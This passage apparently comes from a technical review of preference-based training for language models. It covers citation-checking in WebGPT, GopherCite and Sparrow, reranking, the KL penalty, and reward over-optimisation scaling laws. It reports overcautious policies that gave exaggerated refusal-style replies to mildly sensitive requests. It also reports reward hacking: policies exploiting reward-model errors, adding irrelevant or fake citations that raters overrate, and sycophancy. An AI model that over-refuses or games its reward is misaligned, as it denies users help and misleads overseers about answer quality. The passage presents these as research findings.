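Nakano and colleagues give two reasons why having raters check claims against cited passages should improve the data. Raters should make fewer mistakes, because claims can be technical, subjective or vague, while it is usually easier to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Raters should also agree more often, because developers can write a clearer procedure for checking support than for checking truth. WebGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one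 rater called a tie and the other picked an answer. OpenAI didn't collect the same comparisons without references, though, so we can't tell how much the references contributed.

The form of the evidence also matters. According to Menick and colleagues, Google's LaMDA showed only a web address, so users had to find the relevant part of the page themselves. WebGPT and GopherCite both showed the relevant passage.

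Judging whether a passage supports an answer is easier than judging whether the answer is true, partly because the rater does not have to decide whether the passage itself is correct. That depends largely on the search engine and the author of the page.

### WebGPT's references

WebGPT browses the web by issuing commands, such as searching, following a link or scrolling. One command quotes an extract from the current page, and the system saves the extract with the page's title and domain. When browsing ends, the model gets the question and the saved extracts and writes an answer that cites them by number.

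OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons of such answers, nearly all to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). Each comparison took about ten minutes. The full procedure was:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or shouldn't be answered.
2. Read one answer and its references, and rate how trustworthy those references are.
3. Mark how well the references support each claim in the answer, and how relevant the claim is.
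4. Do the same for the other answer.
5. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the rest, and on coherence.
6. Choose the more useful answer overall.

OpenAI didn't require raters to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. When raters chose the better answer overall, OpenAI told them to give the most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, then to whether it answered the question.

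Only the overall choice was used in training. The team tried making the reward model predict some of the other judgements as well, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the overall choice in nine out of ten tasks. The detailed steps therefore mainly served to make raters think before choosing.

OpenAI removed all citations from WebGPT's answers and showed them to new raters, who had minimal instructions. The raters still preferred these answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. GPT-3 without the browser scored lower on both measures.

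WebGPT still sometimes relied on bad sources. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Its raters had judged how trustworthy references were, but Nakano and colleagues say WebGPT didn't seem to learn much of this nuance.

### GopherCite's quotations

GopherCite is a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. It sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search, reads long passages from the resulting pages, and writes a claim, a page title and a quotation in a fixed format. As the model writes the quotation, the system allows only words that continue an exact match with the source, so GopherCite can't invent a quotation, though it can still quote something misleading.

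DeepMind prompted Gopher to produce tens of thousands of answers with quotations and had contractors pick out the good ones, instead of paying people to write demonstrations. This left about 5,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. DeepMind then trained the reward model on about 33,000 comparisons. It gave the model the quotation but not the full page, so that the model had the same information as the raters.

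Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 short factual questions from a dataset called Natural Questions and on 121 questions from ELI5, which need longer explanations. The table shows how often raters found the answers both plausible and supported:

| Answer | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, supervised fine-tuning only | 50% | 36% |
| First answer, after reinforcement learning | 61% | 46% |
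| Best result with reranking | 80% | 67% |
| Human-written answer with its source paragraph | 84% | – |

When DeepMind asked people which answer they preferred, GopherCite's best model tied with the human-written answers to Natural Questions, with 49.5% of the preferences, and lost to the Reddit answers for ELI5, with 42.9%. In the best results, the reward model selected one answer from 64 candidates for Natural Questions and from 16 for ELI5. Each figure has a margin of error of about six to eight percentage points.

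GopherCite also replies "I don't know" if the reward model scores its best candidate answer below a fixed threshold. DeepMind set the threshold so that GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, which raised the share of plausible and supported answers to over 90% on Natural Questions and over 80% on ELI5. The reward model's score worked better for deciding when to decline than the probability the language model assigned to its own answer.

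One threshold works for every question, which is a little surprising because training on comparisons alone doesn't make scores comparable across conversations. But GopherCite's reward model also learned to predict whether each answer was both supported and plausible. That prediction judges each answer on its own, so training on it may have made the scores more comparable.

GopherCite's biggest weakness appeared on TruthfulQA. Raters found 59% of its answers supported and plausible, but when other raters judged the answers against the test's lists of correct and incorrect replies, only 22% were true and informative. That was barely above the 21% Gopher scored without retrieved evidence. In one example, GopherCite said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

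Menick and colleagues had told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. The raters' comments suggest that many recognised these answers as untrue, but the instructions hadn't prepared them for fiction, satire and slogans. The task also contributed, because GopherCite had to quote something, and a page that repeats a popular saying is often easier to find than one that denies it.

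Some true claims can't be supported by a short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would take a list of every president's occupations to support. Other claims need several sources and an argument that connects them, but GopherCite could use only one quotation per answer.

### Sparrow's four options

GopherCite always gives evidence, which suits a system that only answers factual questions. In a conversation, people also say things like "How are you?", which don't call for a quotation from the web. Sparrow therefore has to select at each turn whether to show evidence.

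DeepMind added two participants, Search Query and Search Result, to the transcript that the language model continues. To answer with evidence, the model first writes a search query from the conversation so far. The system sends the query to Google and cuts a fragment of up to 500 characters from a result, around the snippet Google shows. The model then writes its answer using this fragment, which the rater sees beside the answer.

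For Sparrow's 32,405 four-option comparisons, the usual design was two answers written without evidence and two written after a search. Raters went through these steps:

1. Before seeing any answers, they said whether the AI should search the internet to support its reply.
2. For each answer with evidence, they said whether it was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.
3. For each answer without evidence, they said whether it was plausible and whether quoted facts from the internet could support it.
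4. They chose the best of the four.

The reward model's input includes the earlier messages between the user and Sparrow, but not the earlier searches. An option without evidence is entered as the reply alone, while one with evidence is entered as the query, the fragment and the reply joined together. The score then covers all three, so a good answer can lose because its query was badly chosen.

DeepMind also added shortened versions of these comparisons, in which the options with evidence stop after the search query or after the search result. These train the reward model to predict, before an answer is written, whether raters will prefer it. For example, the model should give a high score to a sensible query about a factual question and a low score to any query made in response to a greeting.

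The judgements of support went into the part of Sparrow's loss labelled L_class in the previous section. For each answer with evidence, the reward model predicts whether the rater found it both supported and plausible, and the loss is

L_class = −log q

where q is the probability it gave to the rater's actual judgement. Unlike a comparison, this label records whether an answer's evidence was good enough, even when all the options were weak.

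Sparrow doesn't use this prediction directly when it chooses an answer, but the prediction shares most of its parameters with the score, so training on it can change the score indirectly. Glaese and colleagues report that the extra loss improved their reward model, unlike the similar attempt with WebGPT.

### How one choice teaches two things

Suppose a user asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and the current reward model gives these invented scores to four options:

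| Option | Answer | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 330 metres | A passage that gives the height | 0.4 |
| B | It opened in 1889 | A passage about the opening | 0.2 |
| C | 330 metres | None | 0.9 |
| D | About 200 metres | None | −0.5 |

The rater chooses A, and DeepMind splits this choice into three pairs. Leaving out the random distractor, the table shows the Bradley–Terry prediction for each pair and the force with which training pushes the two scores apart:

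| Pair | Predicted chance that A wins | Force | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 0.45 | The answer and the search behind it |
| A and C | 38% | 0.62 | Only the evidence |
| A and D | 71% | 0.29 | The answer and the evidence |

A and B both have evidence, so this pair trains the reward model to score A's search and answer higher. A and C state the same fact, so that pair trains it to score an answer to this question higher when it has evidence. The second pair changes the reward model most because it had scored C above A. The pair A and D doesn't show whether A won because it was correct or because it had evidence, and separating the two takes many other comparisons.

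If the user had asked "How are you?", the rater would probably have chosen a reply without evidence, and the comparisons would have trained the reward model to prefer answers without it. The reward model scores each answer in the context of the conversation, so it can learn to favour evidence for factual questions and penalise it in small talk. Sparrow then generates candidates with and without evidence and shows the user the highest-scoring one, with its source if it has one. DeepMind also asked raters whether Sparrow should search, but didn't train it on their answers.

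### How well Sparrow used evidence

When raters thought a reply needed evidence and Sparrow provided some, they found the answer supported and plausible 78% of the time. This figure rests on 220 answers, so its 90% margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points. (The paper prints 2.8 points, but that is one standard error.)

The 78% leaves out the turns where Sparrow should have shown evidence and didn't. Multiplying it by the share of turns where Sparrow did show evidence gives a fuller comparison:

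| System | Showed evidence when needed | Supported and plausible when shown | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model that always searches | 100% | 61% | 61% |
| Prompted model, best of 8 answers | 88% | 71% | 62% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 8 | 91% | 76% | 69% |
| Sparrow, best of 8 | 84% | 78% | 66% |

By this measure, Sparrow leads the simplest system by only five points and does slightly worse than the model with supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is a bit unfair to Sparrow, because leaving out evidence was sometimes the right decision.

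In a test of 631 turns, including 100 conversational questions, Sparrow and the raters agreed more than 90% of the time on whether a turn needed evidence. Judging from the paper's other figures, raters wanted evidence in roughly two fifths of the turns, so an agent that never cited anything would have agreed with them only about 60% of the time. Sparrow's level of agreement is impressive for a system whose only training in when to cite came from people's choices between answers.

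In 7% of turns, raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none. In about half of these, the raters decided after reading Sparrow's reply that it didn't need evidence. In other cases Sparrow had correctly declined to answer, for instance when the question was medical, or the search had found nothing useful. Some were labelling mistakes.

Sparrow's evidence was about as good as GopherCite's when both answered the same 121 ELI5 questions. Raters found 54% of Sparrow's answers supported and plausible and 59% of GopherCite's, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet they preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time, apparently for reasons other than better support.

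### The correctness check

Support doesn't guarantee truth, so DeepMind also ran a small test of correctness. Raters held 200 conversations in which they asked factual questions and follow-ups, half with Sparrow and half with the prompted baseline that never searches. Some of the researchers then checked the answers against general knowledge and outside sources. The raters who held the conversations said how trustworthy they had found the AI. Glaese and colleagues report these results:

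| | Baseline without search | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Answers true or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| Answers fully true | 44% | 63% |
| Conversations where the rater found the AI trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% |

An improvement of 19 percentage points is large, but the test doesn't show how much of it came from evidence. Sparrow was also trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it picked the best of eight answers. In a separate test with trivia questions, adding evidence raised accuracy for every group, so search probably accounts for some of the gain.

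The people who judged correctness had also built Sparrow, and its evidence would have made its answers easy to recognise. They left out answers they were unsure about. They also didn't try to make either system fail, and Glaese and colleagues say that anyone looking for incorrect answers from Sparrow can easily find them.

### Short fragments and unchecked sources

Sparrow uses and shows only one fragment of 500 characters, roughly 80 words. DeepMind chose this length because the prompt, conversation and evidence all had to fit into 2,048 tokens. A fragment this short may omit the sentence that qualifies a claim, and unlike WebGPT, Sparrow can't combine several sources. Sparrow also often copies the fragment word for word.

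DeepMind also didn't check whether the sources were reliable. It excluded Reddit from the search results only because many of its test questions came from there, and it kept other forums. A list of approved sites wouldn't fully solve the problem. Menick and colleagues point out that even Wikipedia contains errors and biases, and that no list would cover every claim people ask about.

Unreliable sources can also make harmful answers more convincing. When participants tried to make Sparrow break its rules, it did no better than the baselines on several rules, including those against medical advice and stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues suggest this is partly because Sparrow often found convincing search results for answers on medical or financial topics, and even for stereotyped opinions. There was also less training data for these rules.

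### Do people reward the look of evidence?

In the Eiffel Tower example, the rater chose A over C because A's passage gave the height. A rater in a hurry might have made the same choice just because A had a source. The reward model would learn the same thing from either choice, so the agent might learn to add sources whether or not they support the answer.

Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that their method rewards WebGPT for references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions behind a question, and expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. They also worried that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely too much on those answers.

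Misleading evidence of this kind can pass every check a rater makes. An answer might quote a real study accurately, and the rater might correctly judge that the quote supports the claim, without knowing that several other teams had failed to replicate the study.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied how citations relate to the choices of ordinary users. For seven weeks, they ran an arena for models with web search. The resulting dataset has 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. To study the votes, the researchers added properties of the responses to the Bradley–Terry model:

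log (P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = s_A − s_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, each d is the normalised difference between the responses on one property, and each β measures how strongly that property is associated with winning. For the number of cited sources, β was 0.209, so users tended to choose responses that cited more sources.

To test whether citation quality mattered, the researchers took about 800 conversations and had a language model split each response into claims and compare each cited claim with the web page it cited. The number of supporting citations had a β of 0.285, and the number of irrelevant ones had a β of 0.273. If two responses are otherwise equal, the one that is one unit higher in either number has about a 57% chance of winning. The number of citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

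If these coefficients reflect what users respond to, a reward model trained on their votes would reward an irrelevant citation about 96% as much as a supporting one, which gives an agent very little incentive to find a supporting source.

But these are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Longer responses tend to contain more claims and therefore more citations of every kind, and users also preferred longer responses (β = 0.334). A model that cites a lot may also be better in other ways. An experiment that added irrelevant citations to otherwise identical responses would show more clearly whether the citations themselves affect users' preferences.

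With the number of citations held constant, users also tended to favour responses that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues looked at losing responses that cited Wikipedia, and suggest that its articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for recent news. The votes against Wikipedia therefore don't necessarily mean that users judged sources badly.

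There is also evidence that search improves more than an answer's appearance. WebGPT did well against Reddit answers even with its citations removed. Miroyan and colleagues ran a similar test on a general chat site, comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search. They turned off inline citations so that these couldn't influence the votes. The two versions did about equally well overall, but users preferred the one with search when looking up facts.

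Sparrow's procedure may also have reduced the problem, because its raters had to say whether the evidence supported each answer before they picked the best one. Arena users can vote without reading the sources. DeepMind didn't test whether being asked about the evidence changed raters' choices, so this is only a plausible advantage, and it wouldn't prevent cherry-picking.

### Rewarding accurate citations

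More recent systems check citations separately instead of relying on an overall preference to reward good ones. *DR Tulu* (2025), for example, describes a model that writes long research reports. To calculate its citation reward, *DR Tulu* (2025) first has the system split a report into claims and list the sources cited for each. An AI judge then scores every claim that has citations:

- 1 if the sources fully support it
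- 0.5 if they partly support it
- 0 if they don't support it

A claim with no citation scores 0 if the judge decides it needs one and 1 otherwise. The judge also checks whether the cited text is relevant. A separate part of the reward measures the share of cited sources that exist in the system's records.

Suppose a report makes four claims. The sources fully support the first (scored 1) and partly support the second (0.5), the third needs a citation but has none (0), and the fourth is common knowledge (1). The average score is 0.625. If the model adds an irrelevant source to the fourth claim, the report may look more thorough, but that claim's score drops to 0 and the average to 0.375. *Search Arena* found that irrelevant citations were associated with more user votes.

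It may still be possible to pad a report with irrelevant sources. The judge reads all the sources for a claim as one combined text, so it might not penalise an irrelevant source placed next to a good one.

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a simpler reward for questions with a known answer. A statement that contains the answer earns 0.5 if its citation is correct and loses 0.5 if it is incorrect. If a citation has a probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

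0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5

which is positive only when the citation is more likely to be right than wrong. The model also earns a reward for refusing when a question has no answer in its sources. GopherCite's threshold made it decline such questions after training, while this reward teaches the model itself to decline.

Training for good answers alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model cite accurately. *MCite-RL* (2026) compares two versions of a system that answers questions using images and text, one trained with a reward for citations and one without. The version without the reward became slightly better at citing but soon stopped improving, especially on kinds of data it hadn't trained on. The version with the reward improved further, both on those kinds of data and on the kinds it had trained on. If this also holds for conversations, developers who want accurate citations will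 have to reward them explicitly.

Recent models still make mistakes of this kind. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of grounding, which means keeping an answer faithful to the material provided. The top-ranked model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0% on this test. That score can't be compared directly with Sparrow's 78% because the tasks and the judging are different.

A reward for accurate citations also doesn't penalise a quotation that is accurate but unrepresentative. Both Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy, in which one model looks for evidence for a claim and another for evidence against it. The rater would then see the failed replications next to the original study. Early results, which Glaese and colleagues summarise, were mixed. In one experiment, critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries, but in another, showing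 people arguments for different answers to difficult reading questions didn't make them more accurate.

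## Training the agent to raise the score

Developers can use a reward model to get better answers in two ways. With reranking, they leave the policy as it is, sample several answers to each message, and show the user the one with the highest score. With reinforcement learning, they change the policy so that its first answer tends to score well. Taken too far, either method can raise the score without giving answers that raters would prefer, because the score only predicts what raters would choose.

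### Reranking

Each time the user writes, Sparrow produces eight candidates. It writes four answers directly, without evidence. It also writes two search queries, takes up to two results for each, and writes one answer from each result. Glaese and colleagues rank all eight by

combined score = e^r / (e^r + e^a) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where r is the answer's score from the reward model, a is the average score on a set of validation data, and the p's are the rule scores described earlier. The first factor equals σ(r − a), so it is the Bradley–Terry chance that raters would choose this answer over an average one.

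Because this factor can't exceed 1, extra preference counts for less and less, so the rules matter most when several candidates already score well on preference. In the earlier example, an answer that almost certainly breaks one of 23 rules has a second factor of about 0.90. If it scores 2 points above average, its first factor is 0.88 and its combined score is about 0.80, which easily beats an average answer that breaks no rules (0.50). But if it scores 4 points above average and a rival that breaks no rules scores 3 points above, their combined scores are 0.89 and 0.95, and the rival wins.

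Reranking needs no training beyond the reward models, and developers can change the number of candidates at any time. But it takes more computing for every reply. Sparrow, for example, writes eight answers for each one it shows. Nakano and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more candidates. Some reranking was nearly always worthwhile, and the best number of candidates rose with the budget, from 4 for the 760-million-parameter version of WebGPT to 16 for the 13-billion version and 64 for the 175-billion version.

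### One reply, one reward

Reinforcement learning is expensive during training but adds nothing to the cost of a reply. In Sparrow's training, each episode consists of a single turn:

1. The system takes an unfinished conversation and the policy writes the next turn, token by token.
2. The reward models score the complete turn. Until then, every token earns zero.
3. The system compares this reward with a prediction that the network made while writing.
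4. If the reward was higher than predicted, training makes the tokens in that turn more probable. If it was lower, training makes them less probable.

When a turn scores 1.1 and the network predicted 0.3, training reinforces the turn in proportion to the difference, 0.8. A turn that scores exactly what the network predicted gets no reinforcement, however good it is. This keeps easy conversations, where almost any reply scores well, from dominating the training.

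For Sparrow's own answers, the reward is

reward = preference + average rule score − β × (number of tokens) − γ × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0)

The preference score has no upper limit, while each rule score lies between 0 and 1, so if they were added directly, the one that varied more would dominate the total. DeepMind therefore normalises each score by subtracting its recent average and dividing by its recent standard deviation. A small constant, β, encourages concise answers. The constant γ, which penalises badly formatted turns, is large because such a turn can break the transcript that the language model continues.

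The policy only improves on the kinds of conversation it meets in training, so DeepMind drew the conversations from four sources:

- questions from ELI5
- real conversations with people, some of them adversarial, cut off at a random point
- provocative questions written by a prompted version of Chinchilla
- conversations that Sparrow had with itself

In this self-play, Sparrow writes the user's turns and the search queries as well as its own answers. If a turn has the right format and earns at least a minimum reward, the system adds it to the conversation, which becomes the starting point for a later episode. A conversation can grow to 12 turns this way, but the reward still covers only one turn at a time.

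Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's assistant to write one reply to each prompt, rather than having it talk to itself. About 137,000 of the prompts came from their comparison data, and a language model wrote 369,000 more in imitation of those.

### The KL penalty

If training only rewarded a high score, the policy would end up giving whichever answer the reward model liked best, every time. To discourage this, developers charge the policy for moving away from the model it started from. The objective is to maximise

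average score − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and λ sets the size of the charge. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

over answers y drawn from the new policy. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely gave.

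Suppose a user asks how to renew a passport, and the starting model gives one of two answers. Answer A describes the procedure correctly. Answer B adds an official-looking link to a page that doesn't exist. The reward model has learned from raters to overrate such links.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the starting model | 95% | 5% |
| Score | 1 | 2 |
| KL if the policy always gives this answer | 0.05 | 3.00 |
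| Score minus penalty, λ = 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Score minus penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Without the penalty, B wins. With λ at 0.5, always giving B costs 1.5 points, and A wins.

A policy can do better still by mixing the two answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the standard formula for the best mixture, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

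π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ)

With λ at 0.5, this gives A 72% of the time and B 28%, for a total of 1.14. With λ at 0.2, B's share rises to 89%. A and B are equally likely when λ is about 0.34.

The penalty counted against B only because the starting model rarely gave that answer. An excellent answer that was just as rare would get the same penalty. The penalty is useful as long as the reward model's worst mistakes are on unusual answers, which is likely because raters saw few of them.

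DeepMind gave the KL penalty a weight of 0.2 on normalised rewards, while Anthropic used 0.001 on the raw score. In Anthropic's training, the KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues suspect they could have left it out.

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above so that an answer's score depends on how much the policy has raised that answer's probability, then fits the policy to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.

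### What each method gained

In WebGPT, reranking worked better than reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the top-ranked of 64 answers from an imitation-trained model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning to those from the imitation-trained model 58% of the time.

Both methods used the same reward model, and Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Making 64 attempts applies more computing to each question. The web is also unpredictable, and a system that makes many attempts can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. The reward model had learned mostly from answers by imitation-trained and reranked models, so it may have been harder to exploit by reranking. Reinforcement learning also has many settings to tune, while reranking has almost none.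 Choosing the imitation baseline's training length and sampling randomness more carefully closed much of the gap the team had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning.

Combining reinforcement learning with reranking improved WebGPT's answers little more than reranking alone. Nakano and colleagues point out that both methods optimize against the same reward model, and that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied. Reranking gains less when the 64 answers it chooses from are similar.

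In Sparrow, reranking and reinforcement learning worked better together than either did alone. Reranking raised the preference rate of the prompted, fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning models. The reinforcement-learning model with eight candidates had the best combination of preference and rule-following, and people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. One possible reason for the difference from WebGPT is that DeepMind decided at random whether Sparrow would search during reinforcement learning. The policy therefore never learned when to show evidence, and reranking made that decision instead.

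The gains from reinforcement learning look smaller on the quality of evidence, where most of the improvement came from reranking. Sparrow's answers were supported and plausible 78% of the time with eight candidates and 68% with two. The fine-tuned model reached 76% with eight candidates but only 57% with a single answer.

Anthropic's results favour reinforcement learning more. The more candidates an answer was chosen from, the more its workers preferred it, up to the 64 tested. But Bai and colleagues estimate very roughly that their final policies did about as well or better with a single answer. Workers also preferred those policies' replies to professional writers' about 57% of the time, though the team says this may not carry over to real tasks.

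### Helpfulness against harmlessness

DeepMind also trained versions of Sparrow on the preference score alone. Raters much preferred their answers to the prompted model's, but these versions broke rules more often when people tried to make them do so. An agent that always engages with the question pleases raters who want an answer, but a malicious user can get it to break rules more easily.

Adding the rule model's scores to the reward reduced the rule-breaking, and so did including adversarial conversations in training. Doing both gave the lowest rate of violations, and raters still clearly preferred the resulting agent to the prompted model.

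Bai and colleagues at Anthropic measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by training one reward model only on helpfulness comparisons and another only on harmlessness comparisons, then testing each on the other kind. Both did far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When a user asks for help with a bank robbery, for example, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one, so a reward model trained on one kind of comparison tends to choose the wrong answer on the other.

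Training reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons recovered good accuracy on both, especially in large models. To see how much the balance mattered, the team gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their usual weight. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest, which had 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can apply a different standard to each.

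Even with a good reward model, helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted in the policy. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and earns close to the highest possible harmlessness score, while being helpful takes much more skill. As a result, the policies had gone too far in pursuing harmlessness and not far enough in pursuing helpfulness.

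Bai and colleagues would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. Their data contained few examples of this, because workers testing for harm had picked the more harmful reply at each turn. The team partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, but workers judging only helpfulness still preferred a policy trained for helpfulness alone.

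Both kinds of score miss some harms. DeepMind tested Sparrow for stereotypes on a scale from −1 (always challenges the stereotype) to 1 (always reinforces it). Reinforcement learning raised the result from 0.06 to 0.10 on questions about who a pronoun refers to, and from 0.05 to 0.10 on questions that gave too little information to answer. The second increase was largely because the trained policy was less likely to say that it didn't know. A rater or a rule model can't detect this bias from one conversation because it appears only across many.

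### When the score and the quality part

Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the score after the answers have stopped getting better. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the form researchers usually study, the policy finds answers that the reward model scores highly but the raters would not. The "smart copiers", summarisers that copied whole sentences, are a related problem, but in that case the raters themselves rewarded the wrong thing.

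Bai and colleagues tested whether the policy was taking advantage of errors in its reward model. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained the policy against one and used the other only to check the results. The two models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out model, because the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the model it was trained against.

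This test needs no new human data, but it misses any mistake that both reward models share. If workers overrate broken links, both halves of the data will contain that error, and both models will score the links too highly. The test also showed that larger reward models were harder to exploit.

As a more direct check, Anthropic's workers compared versions of the policy from different points in training. They saw less improvement than the reward model had predicted. A considerable part of the gap arose because the predictions were based on replies to existing conversations, while in the workers' tests the policies had helped to write the conversation from the start.

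Early in training, Bai and colleagues found a simple relation:

gain in score ≈ constant × √KL

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the KL. They explain this with a short argument. If training changes the policy by a small amount δ, the average score changes roughly in proportion to δ. KL is at its minimum of zero when the policy hasn't moved, so near that point it grows with δ². The gain therefore grows with the square root of KL. The relation held for much of the training, which suggests the policies stayed fairly close to where they began.

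### The scaling laws of 2022

The square-root relation describes the score, which keeps rising even when quality falls. Measuring quality required far more human judgements than Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could afford to buy, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

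Writing d for √KL, they found that the gold score follows

d × (α − β × d) for reranking

d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For reranking, KL follows from the number of candidates n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, reranking would give these results:

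| Candidates | KL | Gain with no over-optimisation (β = 0) | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), which here means about 150 candidates. With 22,000 candidates, the answer is no better than with 6, and with 24 million the whole benefit is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for reranking using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

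Gao and colleagues link α to ordinary noise and β to a different cause. Suppose a reward model's score equals the true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. Choosing a high score then selects for lucky errors as much as for quality, so only half of the predicted gain is real. Quality still rises, however, so this noise can't explain why it eventually falls. It can fall only once the policy reaches answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expect failures like this to account for most of β.

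Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the quality of both peaked at almost the same KL.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL than reranking to reach the same quality, so we can't use KL to judge which method is closer to over-optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same score from the small reward model, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

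The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but quality at any given KL was the same with or without it, so developers could have achieved as much by stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. Policies trained without a separate reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes how often GPT-4 preferred these policies' answers.

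The gold model stands in for human judgement and is correct by definition, which probably makes the problem look smaller than it is. With real raters, quality can also fall because their choices differ from what they want or need. Sycophancy, which a later section covers, is one example.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how α and β change with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues approached the question from theory. They treat the quality of each answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain from M comparisons can't exceed

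σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all answers that would be relevant to a given prompt. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit. With a small KL, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use what the comparisons contain. With a large one, the data are the bottleneck, and further optimisation can only exploit errors.

The limit on useful KL grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so doubling M raises the limit by only about 0.7. The achievable gain grows even more slowly, with √(log M), which increases by a factor of only 1.4 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

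Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The best quality they could reach followed the predicted curve closely, and much better than M or √M. The evidence for the exact curve is weaker, since log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest model. They chose among up to 8,192 sampled answers, or reweighted them by the formula for the best mixture, instead of training policies. The rule still needs testing with trained policies and human raters.

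### Fresh comparisons and other remedies

The obvious remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of the newest policy's answers, as Anthropic did for its weekly updates. To separate the effect of newer data from that of more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from the start of the project, while the second's were drawn equally from the original, reranked and newest models. Workers clearly preferred the second policy.

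Workers' choices become harder to predict with each round, though. The final reward model agreed with workers on 74% of comparisons from the earliest models, 70% from the reranked ones and 67% from the newest. Trained policies also give less varied answers, so comparing them is less informative. Anthropic reduced this problem by showing workers several versions of the policy at once.

The scaling laws offer a rough estimate of what the rounds are worth. If developers reach the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that quality rises by

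β × d × log k

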